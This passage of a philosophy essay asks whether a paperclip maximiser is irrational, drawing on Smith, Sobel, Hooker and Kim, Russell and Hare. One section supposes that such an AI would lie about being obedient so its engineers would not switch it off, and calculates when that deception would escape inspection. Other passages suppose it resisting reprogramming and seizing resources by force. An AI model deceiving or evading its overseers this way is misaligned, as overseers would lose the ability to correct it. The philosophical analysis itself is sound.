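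Chappell's test shows that Street's portrait doesn't fit the pure case. The remaining objection to the pure case is an intuition that it is irrational. A defender of Street can agree that such a man would be very strange but deny that strangeness is a failure of reason. The same defence can be made of the maximiser. Yudkowsky's account already describes its psychology. It has no belief that paperclips are good, so it doesn't resemble a human with a delusion about them.

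The philosopher Allan Gibbard posed a harder case for Street, an ideally coherent Caligula who aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. If reasons depend entirely on the agent's own values, this Caligula has no reason to stop. Many readers find that conclusion repugnant and take it as evidence against the theory. Street accepts the conclusion, but her view doesn't require anyone to tolerate Caligula, because other people's reasons depend on their own values, and most of them have strong reasons to stop a torturer. Kantians such as Korsgaard deny that a coherent Caligula is possible, since they think anyone who values anything is committed to morality.

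### Would fully coherent desires converge?

Michael Smith tried to answer this kind of relativism in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* by proposing that an outcome is desirable if everyone would want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) restates the conditions such desires must meet, and we can check the maximiser against each of them.

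| Condition | The maximiser |
|---|---|
| The agent is neither ignorant nor mistaken about how to achieve its ends. | More information would change its plans but not its goal. |
| It wants each means in proportion to how much it wants the end and how likely the means is to work. | It weights paperclips by their probability. |
| If imagining an outcome vividly pleases it, it is disposed to bring the outcome about. | It need not feel pleasure, so it need not violate this condition. |
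| Its desires are suitably general. | Its goal mentions no particular person, place or date. |
| Its desires form a maximally coherent and unified set. | It has one final goal, and all its other goals serve it. |

Smith's last and most ambitious condition is that our desires should be systematically justifiable. Bernard Williams's similar account of good deliberation did not include it. Suppose someone wants to visit a sick aunt, help a neighbour move house and give money to a food bank. A general desire that people in need should get help would justify all three, and Smith thinks a set of desires unified in this way is rationally better. The condition also gives Parfit's man a reason to change. A general desire to avoid pain would justify most of what he wants, but his exception for Tuesdays conflicts with it. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, denies that rational deliberation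 has to include seeking this kind of justification.

Even if Smith is right to include it, the step has no effect on the maximiser, which has no scattered desires to bring under a more general one. Suppose we suggest it should want useful objects in general, because paperclips are useful. Adding this desire would give it two final goals, which would conflict whenever the same wire could make either paperclips or staples, so its desires would be less unified. Replacing its old goal with the new one would leave its desires just as unified as before, so unity gives it no reason to switch. A maximiser of staples is in the same position, so the two would never converge.

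Moral theories provide a parallel. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) presents utilitarianism as an especially clear example of a coherent theory, because its single principle, roughly to maximise the good, resolves every conflict within it. But a theory can be coherent in this sense without yielding any attractive moral judgements. Replacing "the good" with "the number of paperclips" leaves the theory's structure unchanged.

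Smith saw in 1994 that unity alone would not produce agreement, because desires can be general and coherent but still arbitrary, so he made convergence a separate requirement. Agreement among all actual people would not be enough to meet it. If everyone wanted only pleasure, that would still be a contingent fact, and people in another possible world might all want something else. The requirement is therefore that every possible being whose desires are immune to the other criticisms must converge, including every possible paperclip maximiser.

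Smith expected argument to produce this convergence. People hold beliefs about what is desirable, and coherence links these beliefs to their desires, so someone persuaded by argument that cruelty is undesirable is under pressure to stop wanting it. But argument can't change desires this way in a maximiser that has no beliefs about what is desirable.

Smith now calls his attempt to establish convergence a failure, because of a problem that arises even between human philosophers. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Singer and Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon adopts a theory based on principles that people could agree to. We could say which of them had reasoned badly only if we knew whose premises were credible. We cannot settle that by appealing to the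 truth about what is desirable, because Smith's theory defines that truth by what ideal reasoners would agree on.

David Sobel raised other doubts much earlier, in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), which begins with matters of taste. Some people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and no amount of information or reflection seems likely to change that. Smith answered by treating a taste as part of a person's circumstances. Smith prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at the local wine bar would be a reason to go there.

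Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for what Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. By contrast, he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For full convergence, all rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share the same ideals. The maximiser's goal is an ideal in Gibbard's sense, because it wants there to be paperclips even in a future where someone has reprogrammed it to want staples, and it would try to prevent the reprogramming. We therefore can't treat its goal as one more circumstance on which everyone could agree.

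Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replies that much of the agreement in history came from force, bad logic, religious authority or a moral vocabulary that people already shared. Smith would need cases in which sound argument alone led people with radically different starting points to agree. Even those cases would be evidence only about human beings, and Sobel points out that killing everyone who disagrees with us wouldn't make us right.

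The most damaging part of the objection is that if reasons exist only where all fully rational agents agree, a single possible maximiser that meets the other conditions would leave the rest of us with no reasons at all, even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. He suggests, but doesn't endorse, the weaker claim that each reason requires agreement only about the thing it concerns. The maximiser would still be a problem for this claim, because it doesn't share our desire to relieve suffering. In *Converging on values* (1999), Donald Hubin is also pessimistic about convergence, and concludes that if there are reasons, we should doubt either Smith's account of them or his insistence that they are the same for everyone.

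Smith has since replaced the argument with one that starts from what an agent is. He thinks we can rank agents much as we rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. The best agents reliably do what they have reason to do, in any circumstances. Smith argues that an agent whose reasons come only from its own desires is less reliable, because its later desires may clash with its earlier ones and other agents may get in its way. He therefore gives the ideal agent a desire that everyone be able to learn and to get what they want, and a desire not to interfere with others as they use these abilities, but leaves its other desires open.

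On this view, an ideal agent could love paperclips, but it would also have to care about other things. The maximiser fails because it helps people or leaves them alone only when that yields more paperclips. However, the argument depends on how Smith measures success. The maximiser already protects its own future pursuit of paperclips, and a powerful one can overcome anybody who interferes. Smith answers that power is a fragile protection, since the agent might easily have met someone stronger. But if a good parasite is one that thrives at its host's expense, a good agent could equally be one that gets what it wants at everyone else's expense. Smith admits that he has not shown that his ideal is the best available.

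### Substantive reasons in the design of AI

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) turn the demand for better ends into advice for engineers. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. Russell compares the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He proposes that machines should instead pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

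A machine that is unsure what is good for the people it serves has a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to them. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. If it lets them decide, and they stop the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A paperclip maximiser is certain of its goal, so it learns nothing from people's objections about what it should pursue.

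Wright and Sparks think Russell's account of intelligence doesn't go far enough, because a machine that efficiently served people's pointless or bad wants would still count as intelligent. They argue that a machine should also reason about which ends are good, and that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is. This would also explain why machines ought to be uncertain, since an agent that asks which ends are worth pursuing must allow that its current ones may be wrong. Wright and Sparks don't require autonomy in Kant's sense, which they think machines may never have.

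Their claim about intelligence doesn't conflict with Bostrom's, because they use "intelligence" to mean more than skill at planning. It also can't rule out that someone will build a paperclip maximiser. The claim is more useful as a recommendation to designers, but designers would still have to decide what counts as a good reason. If they agreed with Parfit, their machine would treat suffering as bad regardless of what anyone valued. If they agreed with Street, it would work out what followed from its own starting values, and a machine that started out valuing paperclips would go on making them.

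### Can "coherent" carry content?

Fogal and Risberg's *Coherence and Incoherence* gives everyday examples of attitudes that fit together, such as preferring strawberries to apples, apples to cherries, and strawberries to cherries. Preferences about paperclips can be coherent in this sense just as preferences about fruit can.

Critics who want a stronger sense of irrationality often appeal to arbitrariness. It looks like a formal fault because it involves treating like cases differently, but to identify it we first have to know which cases are alike. Someone who wants an anaesthetic before surgery also treats two operations differently, and nobody calls that arbitrary. We object to the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays because we think the amount of pain matters and the day of the week doesn't. Gustafsson's money pumps depended on a similar judgement about which differences matter.

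The only difference that matters to the maximiser is whether a piece of wire is bent into a paperclip or into something else, such as a hook. This seems as arbitrary to us as treating Tuesdays differently from other days. But calling the maximiser incoherent for this reason assumes that paperclips don't matter for their own sake, which is the point in dispute.

Parfit could make that assumption openly. In a later essay, *Normativity*, he explains the view that the badness of intense suffering is a necessary truth, just as it is necessary that 5 plus 3 is 8. On that view, the maximiser goes wrong by failing to respond to a truth about what matters, even if its desires are perfectly coherent. To show that it is incoherent, a critic has to start from something the maximiser already accepts or cannot avoid doing. Smith's recent argument starts from what it is to be an agent, and Kantians start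 from what it is to act for a reason.

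## How is the universality of reasons supposed to make unethical action incoherent?

Hooker and Kim, writing about machines in general, try to derive ethics from the difference between acting for a reason and merely behaving. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it pursues its own agenda without human control. Hooker and Kim call this independence and agree that it is dangerous, since an independent care robot might put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner. Autonomy in their sense also requires a rational basis for one's choices. A child who insists that 2 + 2 is 5, and calls this his autonomous choice, has misunderstood the word. They think someone who claims the freedom to harm innocent people makes the same mistake.

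Their argument runs as follows.

1. An action is behaviour that the agent's own reasons can explain.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. So unethical behaviour is not action, and a truly autonomous agent is ethical.

### What counts as an action

On this account, an action is explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons for choosing it. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, because nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought about it first. A brain scanner can detect changes a few seconds before someone decides to move a finger, but the movement is still an action if the person's reasons also explain it.

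The same applies to machines. A 2018 preprint of Hooker and Kim's article, written by Hooker alone, describes a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and its mechanic advised it to stay away from water. If the owner can routinely get answers like this, it is rational to treat the robot as an agent, even if the owner could predict everything it does from its program. Citing the output of a neural network would not be enough, because that output is a cause of the robot's behaviour, not a reason for it.

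The reasons don't have to be good ones. Someone who once had a serious accident on a bridge may avoid it because driving over it makes them nervous, even though the bridge is as safe as any other route. Hooker and Kim count this as an action, since the explanation is coherent. If the person avoided the bridge without having any reason, the accident would only be a cause of their behaviour.

### From my reasons to everyone's

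The argument applies to ethics through universality across agents, which Hooker and Kim call the universality of reason. This principle holds that reasons that justify my act justify it for anyone to whom they apply. In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains* (2018), Hooker admits that he may not know that this is true, but says that all of science accepts it as a working hypothesis and that ethics needs nothing more.

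From this they derive the generalisation principle. An agent must be rational in believing that its reasons for an action are consistent with the assumption that everyone who has those reasons acts the same way.

Suppose I lie simply because deceiving people is convenient. As with Kant's lying promise, if everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies, and my reason for lying would no longer support it. Hooker and Kim argue that by choosing to lie for this reason, I adopt lying as a policy for everyone, whether or not others will copy me, and that I can't coherently do so because I know the policy would defeat my purpose.

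The argument is weakest at the word "adopt". A liar could agree that anyone who finds deception convenient is just as justified in lying, but deny having decided that everyone should lie. A chess player can accept that the opponent has an equally good reason to win and still try to stop them. Hooker argues that students who cheat in an exam contradict themselves, because they think "I should cheat" but also that others with the same reasons should not, since the school would then crack down. But these students only need to hope that the others won't cheat. To get a contradiction, Hooker and Kim need the stronger claim that every choice for myself is a choice for all agents. They take this claim from Kant and refer readers to the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reconstruction of his reasoning, but in their own papers they give little argument that would persuade someone who accepts only that others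 with the same reasons are equally justified.

### The ambulance and the true reason

Because people act for reasons, Hooker and Kim treat every decision as a conditional of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They call this an action plan, which replaces Kant's "maxim". The result of the test depends on how one states the plan, and their main example is an ambulance.

A self-driving ambulance may use its siren and lights in an emergency. Suppose its designer adds a rule for non-emergency patients: if a patient needs to go from X to Y between 9 and 10 a.m., and the siren would save time, use the siren and take route Z. The designer adds similar rules for every other pair of places and every other time of day. Each rule passes the test on its own, because it applies so rarely that other drivers would still give way even if every ambulance followed it.

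But the designer's real reason in every case is that the siren gets patients there faster, so the plan to test is to use the siren whenever it saves time. If all ambulances did that, drivers would start to ignore sirens and using one would no longer save time, so the plan fails.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), turn this into a rule that an action plan must be as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasoning. They imagine an ambulance driver who puts on the siren because heavy traffic is making them late for a meeting with their boss. If the driver would do the same when late to collect their children from day care, the boss is not part of the reason. The driver's actual plan is to use the siren whenever it is very important to be on time and they can get away with it.

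This stops people from passing the test by adding irrelevant details. It also means we need to know what the agent would do in other situations before we can apply the test. Hooker and Kim leave it to humans to work out the most general plan. If a neural network decides when to use the siren, the designer has to find out what would happen if all ambulances followed the network, which could be hard.

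Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to avoid the problem by limiting maxims to an action and a purpose, leaving out circumstances because they let people tailor a maxim to the verdict they want. But people can also describe an action misleadingly. Olson concedes that a murder might pass if the killer's maxim were only to destroy a collection of cells, and assumes that someone has already described the action properly.

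### Lying to protect Anne Frank

Hooker and Kim argue that the universality test permits lying to save a life, which critics often say a Kantian test would forbid. Their example is the workers in an Amsterdam office building who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank and her family were, although the family was hiding in the building. They lied to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with this reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but they still wouldn't learn where anyone was hiding, so the lie would serve its purpose and passes the test.

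The lie told for convenience fails the test because it works only if the listener believes it, while the workers' lie works as long as the listener learns nothing. This answer also depends on how we state the reason. If the workers had lied to convince the police that the building was empty, their plan would have needed the police's trust and would have failed the test. Hooker and Kim can say that convincing the police was not the workers' purpose, which seems right in this case. But where people could be safe only if the police believed the lie, the principle would apparently forbid a lie that most of us would want someone to tell.

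### The principle in logical notation

The 2018 conference paper also states the principle in modal logic, the logic of what is possible and what is necessary. An agent a can generalise its plan only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(a) | All of agent a's reasons for the action apply to a. |
| A(a) | Agent a performs the action. |
| ∧ | and |
| ∀x | for every agent x |
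| C(x) ⇒ A(x) | Agent x takes these reasons as enough to justify the action. This is not logical implication. |
| P(S) | It is physically possible for the statement S to be true. |
| ◇S | The agent can rationally believe S. |
| □S | Rationality requires the agent to believe S. |
| ¬ | not |

Here ◇S means ¬□¬S, so an agent can rationally believe S unless rationality requires it to believe that S is false. For the whole formula to hold, a must be able to rationally believe that three things could be true together: a's reasons apply, a acts on them, and everyone has the same plan.

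Hooker and Kim apply this to a thief in a department store. The thief has two reasons for stealing a watch from an open display:

- C₁(a): a would like a new watch.
- C₂(a): a can get away with stealing one.

If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system. C₂(a) would then be false, so the three things can't all be true together and the plan fails. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) states the thief's plan more generally, as stealing any item on display, because the justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch.

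The formula has to include C(a) and A(a) because everyone could plan to steal whenever they could get away with it, even in a world of locked display cases where they would never get the chance. Theft fails the universality test because the thief's own reasons must still apply in that world.

P causes a difficulty, though, because it is physically possible for shopkeepers to leave watches lying about in a world full of thieves, however foolish that would be. The formula therefore condemns theft only if we assume that shopkeepers react as they normally would.

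Olson goes further and gives step-by-step proofs, including one that formalises Kant's example of the lying promise. Olson supposes that Karli, who wants money to travel, wills a world where everyone who wants travel money falsely promises to repay a loan. Adding her own plan to that world leads to a contradiction, because her plan requires the promise to get her the money, which it doesn't in that world.

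One premise of the proof is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever breaks one. This premise is too strong, because Karli's single false promise would then defeat itself without any universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional broken promises and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". So the proof doesn't yet show that the contradiction comes from universalising.

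### Respecting other agents' plans

Under the 2019 wording of Hooker and Kim's second principle, it is unethical for me to choose an action plan if rationality requires me to believe that the plan interferes with another agent's action plan. The preprint's version prohibits interference only with the other agent's ethical plans.

Their argument again relies on universality. Suppose I override your plans for certain reasons. You could conceivably have the same reasons to override mine. Since reasons don't depend on who has them, I am endorsing the defeat of my own plans in that case, and so, they say, I am "deciding not to do what I decide to do". Someone who doubts that choosing for oneself means choosing for everyone will doubt this step too, because I can admit that you would be justified in stopping me without deciding that you should.

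The principle allows some coercion. Suppose you start to cross the street to catch a bus, and your robot companion pulls you back because it has seen a car that you haven't. Your plan was to cross if no cars were coming, so the robot has not interfered with it. Similarly, if a patient knowingly accepts the risk of complications from surgery, their plan to travel afterwards becomes a plan to travel if there are no complications, so a surgeon whose operation leads to complications doesn't interfere with it. The principle also permits stopping a thief, because theft is not a coherent plan. But the coercion must prevent only the unethical behaviour. A robot may not lock you in a closet to stop you from cheating on your taxes, because that would also stop you from doing other things.

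Often nobody can tell in advance whose plans an act will interfere with, as when someone throws a bomb into a crowd. Hooker and Kim therefore add a principle of joint autonomy, which forbids plans that are bound to interfere with the plans of some group of people, provided the group's plans are compatible with one another. Hooker criticises Ford on similar grounds for not repairing the Pinto's fuel tank in the 1970s. The repair would have cost $11 per car for 12.5 million cars and prevented a projected 180 deaths, and Ford judged that the cost exceeded the benefit. Hooker argues that the managers knew people would die, and that drivers had not agreed to the risk of a defect they didn't know about.

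### Checking plans against the facts

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply the principles to value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on acceptable values. They object to systems that learn ethics only by watching people, because the fact that people do something doesn't imply that they ought to do it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks.

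They propose that ethical theory supply the principles and observation supply the facts. For each action plan, the principles yield a "test proposition", which must be true if the plan is ethical. For the ambulance, the test proposition is that using a siren would still save time if all ambulances used theirs on every trip. A machine-learning system could then estimate whether this is true from observations of how drivers behave. The part of the AI system that makes ethical decisions must consist of explicit if–then rules, because otherwise there would be no plans to test.

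Kim and colleagues also use a third principle, which applies to plans that pass the other two tests. From these, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe will produce the most utility, such as happiness, for everyone affected. They need this principle because the autonomy principle is lenient about risk. In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or badly injure the pedestrian. Braking might cause a crash, but it doesn't violate the second driver's autonomy, because braking without a crash is possible, even if improbable. By the same reasoning, a very dangerous plan could respect autonomy as long as it might turn out harmless, and only the third principle would count against it.

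In this work, the reasons being tested are usually the human designer's, so the proposal could help engineers even if no machine ever becomes autonomous in Hooker and Kim's sense. The paper doesn't try to prove that the principles are correct or complete, so it adds no support to the claim that unethical agents are incoherent.

### Persons and mere means

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that the three principles leave out what matters most in Kant. Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating any person, including oneself, merely as a means. To follow it, a machine would have to recognise who is a person and distinguish using someone as a means, as we all do with a shopkeeper, from using them merely as a means. McDonald thinks this takes ethical insight, which no amount of descriptive data can replace. Software that perfectly distinguished humans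 from everything else would still lack the concept of a person, which philosophers define in several incompatible ways.

McDonald supports this with two cases. In the first, the buyers of a self-driving car sign a contract that keeps them locked inside unless they are about to do whatever benefits the most people. In the second, a whole society agrees that when a crash is unavoidable, a car may swerve into a group of pedestrians smaller than the group inside it. In each case everyone has consented, everyone could adopt the policy, and it maximises utility, so McDonald concludes that both arrangements pass all three tests, even though both seem to treat people as mere means.

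Hooker and Kim have a partial answer. Consent excuses interference only if giving it is a coherent action plan, so they could argue that signing away one's freedom to leave a car isn't coherent. But they would have to show where the contradiction lies, and a buyer who knowingly accepts the lock in return for a cheaper car doesn't obviously contradict themselves. They could also say that their duties are owed to agents, whom we recognise by their ability to give reasons, so the machine needs no deeper concept of a person. This would make the machine's task easier, but it wouldn't protect a baby, who cannot give reasons. Any duties to the baby would have to come from the utility principle.

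McDonald also objects that the autonomy principle is too strict. If two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, the one who reaches the table first does nothing wrong by taking it. This objection is easier to meet. If each guest plans to take the slice if it is still there, the slower guest's condition no longer holds once the slice is gone, as with the pedestrian who planned to cross only if no cars were coming.

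McDonald also complains that Kim and colleagues test only for contradictions in conception, so a plan never to help others passes their test, although Kant rejected it as a contradiction in the will. Olson's logic includes a test for contradictions in the will. Anyone who wills anything must be alive, and Olson assumes that every rational agent needs help from others to stay alive, so willing a world without help contradicts a condition of willing anything. Olson defends this assumption by pointing out that we are finite creatures who need care as infants and doctors when we are ill. The conclusion therefore depends on the agent's needs as well as on logic.

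### Is deliberate wrongdoing mere behaviour?

According to Hooker, an agent with inconsistent reasons "is not acting at all", and its behaviour is ethically equivalent to a twitch or the buzzing of a bee. This is hard to believe of a fraudster who spends months forging documents and rehearsing answers to likely questions. We can explain each step by what the fraudster wants and believes, and often use those reasons to predict the next step, but we can't explain or predict a twitch this way.

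Hooker and Kim can reply that the fraudster is still an agent, because an agent is any being capable of action, and a person who hiccups doesn't stop being one. They can also deny that their view lets wrongdoers off. Hooker proposes in his preprint that we give up the idea of responsibility altogether, because physical and social causes determine all behaviour, right or wrong. We can still judge behaviour to be wrong, and punish people when that helps prevent more of it.

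These replies explain how we could treat wrongdoers if the theory were true, but they don't show that the fraudster's reasons fail to explain the fraud. To show this, Hooker and Kim need a special sense of "explain". They say that an agent's reasons are what it consciously takes to justify its action, not the action's psychological causes. On this view, a justification that contradicts itself justifies nothing, so it cannot explain the action in the way reasons are supposed to.

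But we often explain what people do by reasoning that contains a mistake. A student who forgets to carry a digit gets the wrong sum, and the faulty calculation explains the answer. The thief in the department store reasons better than the student, since the thief does want a watch and can get away with taking one. The contradiction appears only when we assume that everyone else steals too, which the thief knows is false. Hooker and Kim required only that the nervous driver's reasons make sense of avoiding the bridge, and by that low standard the thief's reasons explain the theft.

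Hooker and Kim could fall back on the weaker claim that wrongdoing is action on reasons that cannot justify it. That is much easier to accept, but it means an unethical machine could still act, and do so very effectively. If they keep the stronger claim that unethical action is incoherent, a machine that lies and plans with great skill is merely independent, not autonomous. They themselves warn that an independent machine can ignore any code of ethics the law requires its designers to program into it.

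## Does the aim of making as many paperclips as possible pass the test?

Hooker and Kim apply their test to lies, thefts and broken agreements, mostly by agents with ordinary human purposes. To apply it to the paperclip maximiser, we have to state the maximiser's maxim, which we can do in two ways. The agent-neutral version is "If an action will lead to more paperclips than any alternative, I will do it, so that there are more paperclips." The agent-relative version is "If an action will serve my goal better than any alternative, I will do it, so that my goal is served."

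A maximiser alone in the universe would behave the same way on the agent-relative and agent-neutral readings of its maxim. The readings differ once we imagine other agents with the same maxim, because an agent that wants staples could share the agent-relative maxim but not the agent-neutral one.

The table shows how each reading does on four checks. The check on dismantling comes from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who asked people to imagine having their own principles applied to them. The others come from Kant and from Hooker and Kim.

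| Check | "That there be more paperclips" | "That my goal be served" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the reason acts on it | Passes, because more makers mean more paperclips | Depends on the means: trading for wire passes, stealing it fails |
| Deception as a means | Depends on how one describes the maxim and how many agents share it | Fails, because every agent has a goal that lies could serve |
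| Accepting one's own dismantling for wire | Passes | Fails if granting a rival's reason means wanting the rival to succeed |
| Respect for others' plans | Fails | Fails |

### A world of paperclip makers

Under the generalisation principle, we imagine that everyone who has the maximiser's reason acts on it, and ask whether the reason still supports the action. False promises stop working once everybody makes them, but making paperclips still serves the maximiser's aim when others do it too. If one agent makes 1,000 paperclips a day and nine others do the same, there will be 10,000 a day, which the first agent prefers. It would also welcome being replaced by a more efficient maker.

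The makers could still get in each other's way. Suppose two mines each hold enough ore for 500,000 paperclips, and two makers, each with time for only one trip, both set off for the nearer mine. Together they would make 500,000 paperclips instead of a million. But since both want to maximise the same total, neither has any reason to hide its plans, and they could avoid the problem with a short message about which mine each will use.

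The aim also passes Kant's own version of the check, in which the maxim becomes a law of nature that everybody follows. People would grow food only when feeding a worker led to more paperclips, and the human race would probably die out. We can imagine such a world without contradiction. The maximiser can also will it, unless it needs something that this world lacks. It may need people to run its power stations, for example, but people who wanted only paperclips would run them for as long as doing so led to more paperclips.

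It seems wrong that such an aim should pass. It passes because everyone in the imagined world wants paperclips as much as the maximiser does, so nobody objects. Real people would object if the maximiser took their homes apart for metal. Asking "What if everybody did that?" means supposing that these victims share the aim, which removes their objections. Hare's check is instead a form of "How would you like it if somebody did that to you?", which takes those objections into account.

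### Lying for paperclips

A newly built maximiser would probably have to lie. Its engineers would switch it off if they knew its goal, so it would assure them that it will always obey.

Suppose engineers run 1,000 AI systems, all of which say they are obedient. The engineers know roughly how many are lying, and will inspect every system if they think more than 5 per cent are. The maxim to test is "If a lie will lead to more paperclips, I will tell it." If only one system is a maximiser, no other system has its reason for lying, so the engineers go on trusting the systems, the lie works and the maxim passes. If 900 are maximisers, all 900 lie, the engineers inspect every system and the lies fail, so the maxim fails too. Because the threshold for inspection is 5 per cent, the maxim passes only if there are no more than 50 maximisers.

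A Kantian may object that this maxim is too narrow. If we describe it more broadly, as "I will lie whenever that serves my final goal", every agent with a final goal shares it. Nobody would then believe anyone, so the maxim fails for the same reason as the lying promise.

Hooker and Kim's rule that an action plan must be as general as the agent's actual reasoning doesn't support this objection. The maximiser would never lie to get staples, or even to save itself unless its survival led to more paperclips. Paperclips are an essential part of its reason for lying, so the narrow description of its plan is the accurate one. Its single-mindedness helps it pass the test, because an ordinary liar, who lies for many different purposes, shares the general plan with a great many people.

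Hare would have agreed that a narrow maxim can be universal, because he distinguished universality from generality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* calls this distinction his most important indisputable contribution. A principle is universal if it doesn't single out any individual, and more general the wider the range of cases it covers. Gale, in *Hare's Error*, quotes Hare's example of two principles, "Never kill people" and a longer one that makes exceptions for self-defence, adultery and judicial execution. They are equally universal, although the longer one is more specific. "Lie if it will lead to more paperclips" doesn't single anyone out either. A critic who wants to exclude it must also require generality, and say how much is enough.

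A complaint going back to Hegel is that Kant's test is empty because it only finds contradictions with things we have already decided to keep. Universal theft would destroy property, but a world without property is not contradictory. The maximiser's lie fails the test only when its plan depends on other people's trust. If it became strong enough to take the metal by force, it would no longer need to deceive anyone, and this objection to its conduct would no longer apply. The check on deception therefore applies more often to a weak maximiser than to a powerful one.

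### Hare's fanatic

Hare based his own test on the meaning of "ought". He thought that someone who sincerely says a person ought to do something accepts the instruction "let them do it" for that case and every similar one, whoever is involved.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare applied this to a chain of debts. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to imprison their debtors. If B simply decides to imprison A, there may be no argument against it. But if B says that he *ought* to do it, he commits himself to a principle such as "creditors should imprison debtors who won't otherwise pay". He then has to accept "let C put me in prison", which he is unlikely to do. Hare thought the argument worked even if B had no debts, because B would still have to accept prison for himself if he were in A's situation.

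Hare saw that people who care more about an ideal than about their own interests could escape this argument. By interests he meant what people want and the means to it, and by ideals, what they think is pre-eminently good. B's principle fails only because it conflicts with B's interests. Cassam (2021), in *Fanaticism*, retells Hare's main example, in which a liberal asks a Nazi whether he would still want to exterminate all Jews if he found out that he was a Jew himself. Many people would back down, but the fanatical Nazi answers that he would then deserve to die too. He has applied his principle to everyone, including himself, so he passes the test.

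Cassam takes two conditions for fanaticism from Hare's discussion. A fanatic will trample on other people's interests and ideals for the sake of his own ideals, and will also sacrifice his own interests for those ideals. Someone who meets only the first condition is a bully. The fanatic could claim to be morally superior to his opponents, since they drop their principles when these conflict with their interests.

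On the agent-neutral reading, the paperclip maximiser gives the same answer as the Nazi. Suppose it contains enough steel for 50,000 paperclips. It will protect itself as long as it expects to make more than 50,000 others by staying intact. Once it has used up all the other metal it can reach, it will take itself apart, which goes further than the Nazi, who only has to accept his own death in an imaginary case.

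In some ways, the maximiser is a purer case than the Nazi. The Nazi has to override his wish to live, but the maximiser values its survival only as a means to paperclips. The Nazi's ideal also depends on false beliefs about race, and Cassam considers misplaced certainty central to fanaticism. Someone might be able to argue him out of those beliefs, but the maximiser's goal doesn't depend on any belief about what is valuable. Cassam's fanatics see every compromise as a betrayal, while the maximiser will compromise whenever that leads to more paperclips. Cassam could still condemn it for having a perverted ideal, but Hare's test was supposed to make such judgements about what an agent wants unnecessary.

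Norton (1977), in *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?*, blames the fanatic's escape on Hare's strict separation of ideals from interests. Under this separation, the logic of "ought" limits what people can consistently say about interests, but a person ought to do whatever their ideal requires, so logic doesn't prevent anyone from becoming a fanatic.

### Hare's attempt to rule the fanatic out

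Hare later tried to close this gap, first in a 1972 paper and then more fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that to imagine being in someone's position, we have to imagine having their preferences too, and give those preferences as much weight as our own.

In Hare's example, he wants to park his car, but someone's bicycle is in the way and its owner would rather he didn't move it. If Hare's wish has a strength of 5 and the owner's has a strength of 3, then when Hare imagines being the owner, he acquires a wish of strength 3 that the bicycle should stay there in that situation. His wish to park is stronger, so he concludes that he ought to move the bicycle. If the owner's wish had a strength of 8, he would conclude that he ought to leave it alone. The result is a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences as far as possible, counting everyone's equally.

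An ideal then counts as one more preference, whose weight depends on how strongly people hold it and how many of them do. The Nazi's wish for a world without Jews would justify murder only if it outweighed the wishes of millions of people to stay alive. According to *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy* (Munzer 1984), Hare concluded that a fanatic could not, even in theory, think critically about all this and still disagree with utilitarianism.

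If everybody's preferences are equally strong, humanity outweighs a single paperclip maximiser by about eight billion to one. But it is unclear how to measure the strength of the maximiser's preference. The utility scales of decision theory have no natural unit, so we can't compare its utilities with ours. Its preference may have no weight at all if strength depends on feeling, because it need not feel anything, but is about as strong as a preference can be if strength depends on what an agent would give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about whether we can say whose preference is stronger when one person feels a desire but doesn't act on it and another acts without feeling anything.

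The maximiser could also change the result by making ten billion copies of itself. If each copy's preference counted as much as a human being's, Hare's method would favour making paperclips, and Hare would have to accept the fanatic's conclusion as morally right.

Gale accepts Hare's account of moral language for the sake of argument, but denies that it leads to utilitarianism. Universalisability requires us to treat like cases alike, but not to give everyone's preferences equal weight. We can give one party's preferences more weight, provided we do the same in every relevantly similar case. The principle "Count a wish for paperclips a trillion times as much as any other wish, whoever has it" would satisfy this requirement. Equal weight for all is an extra moral premise, and a maximiser has no reason to accept it.

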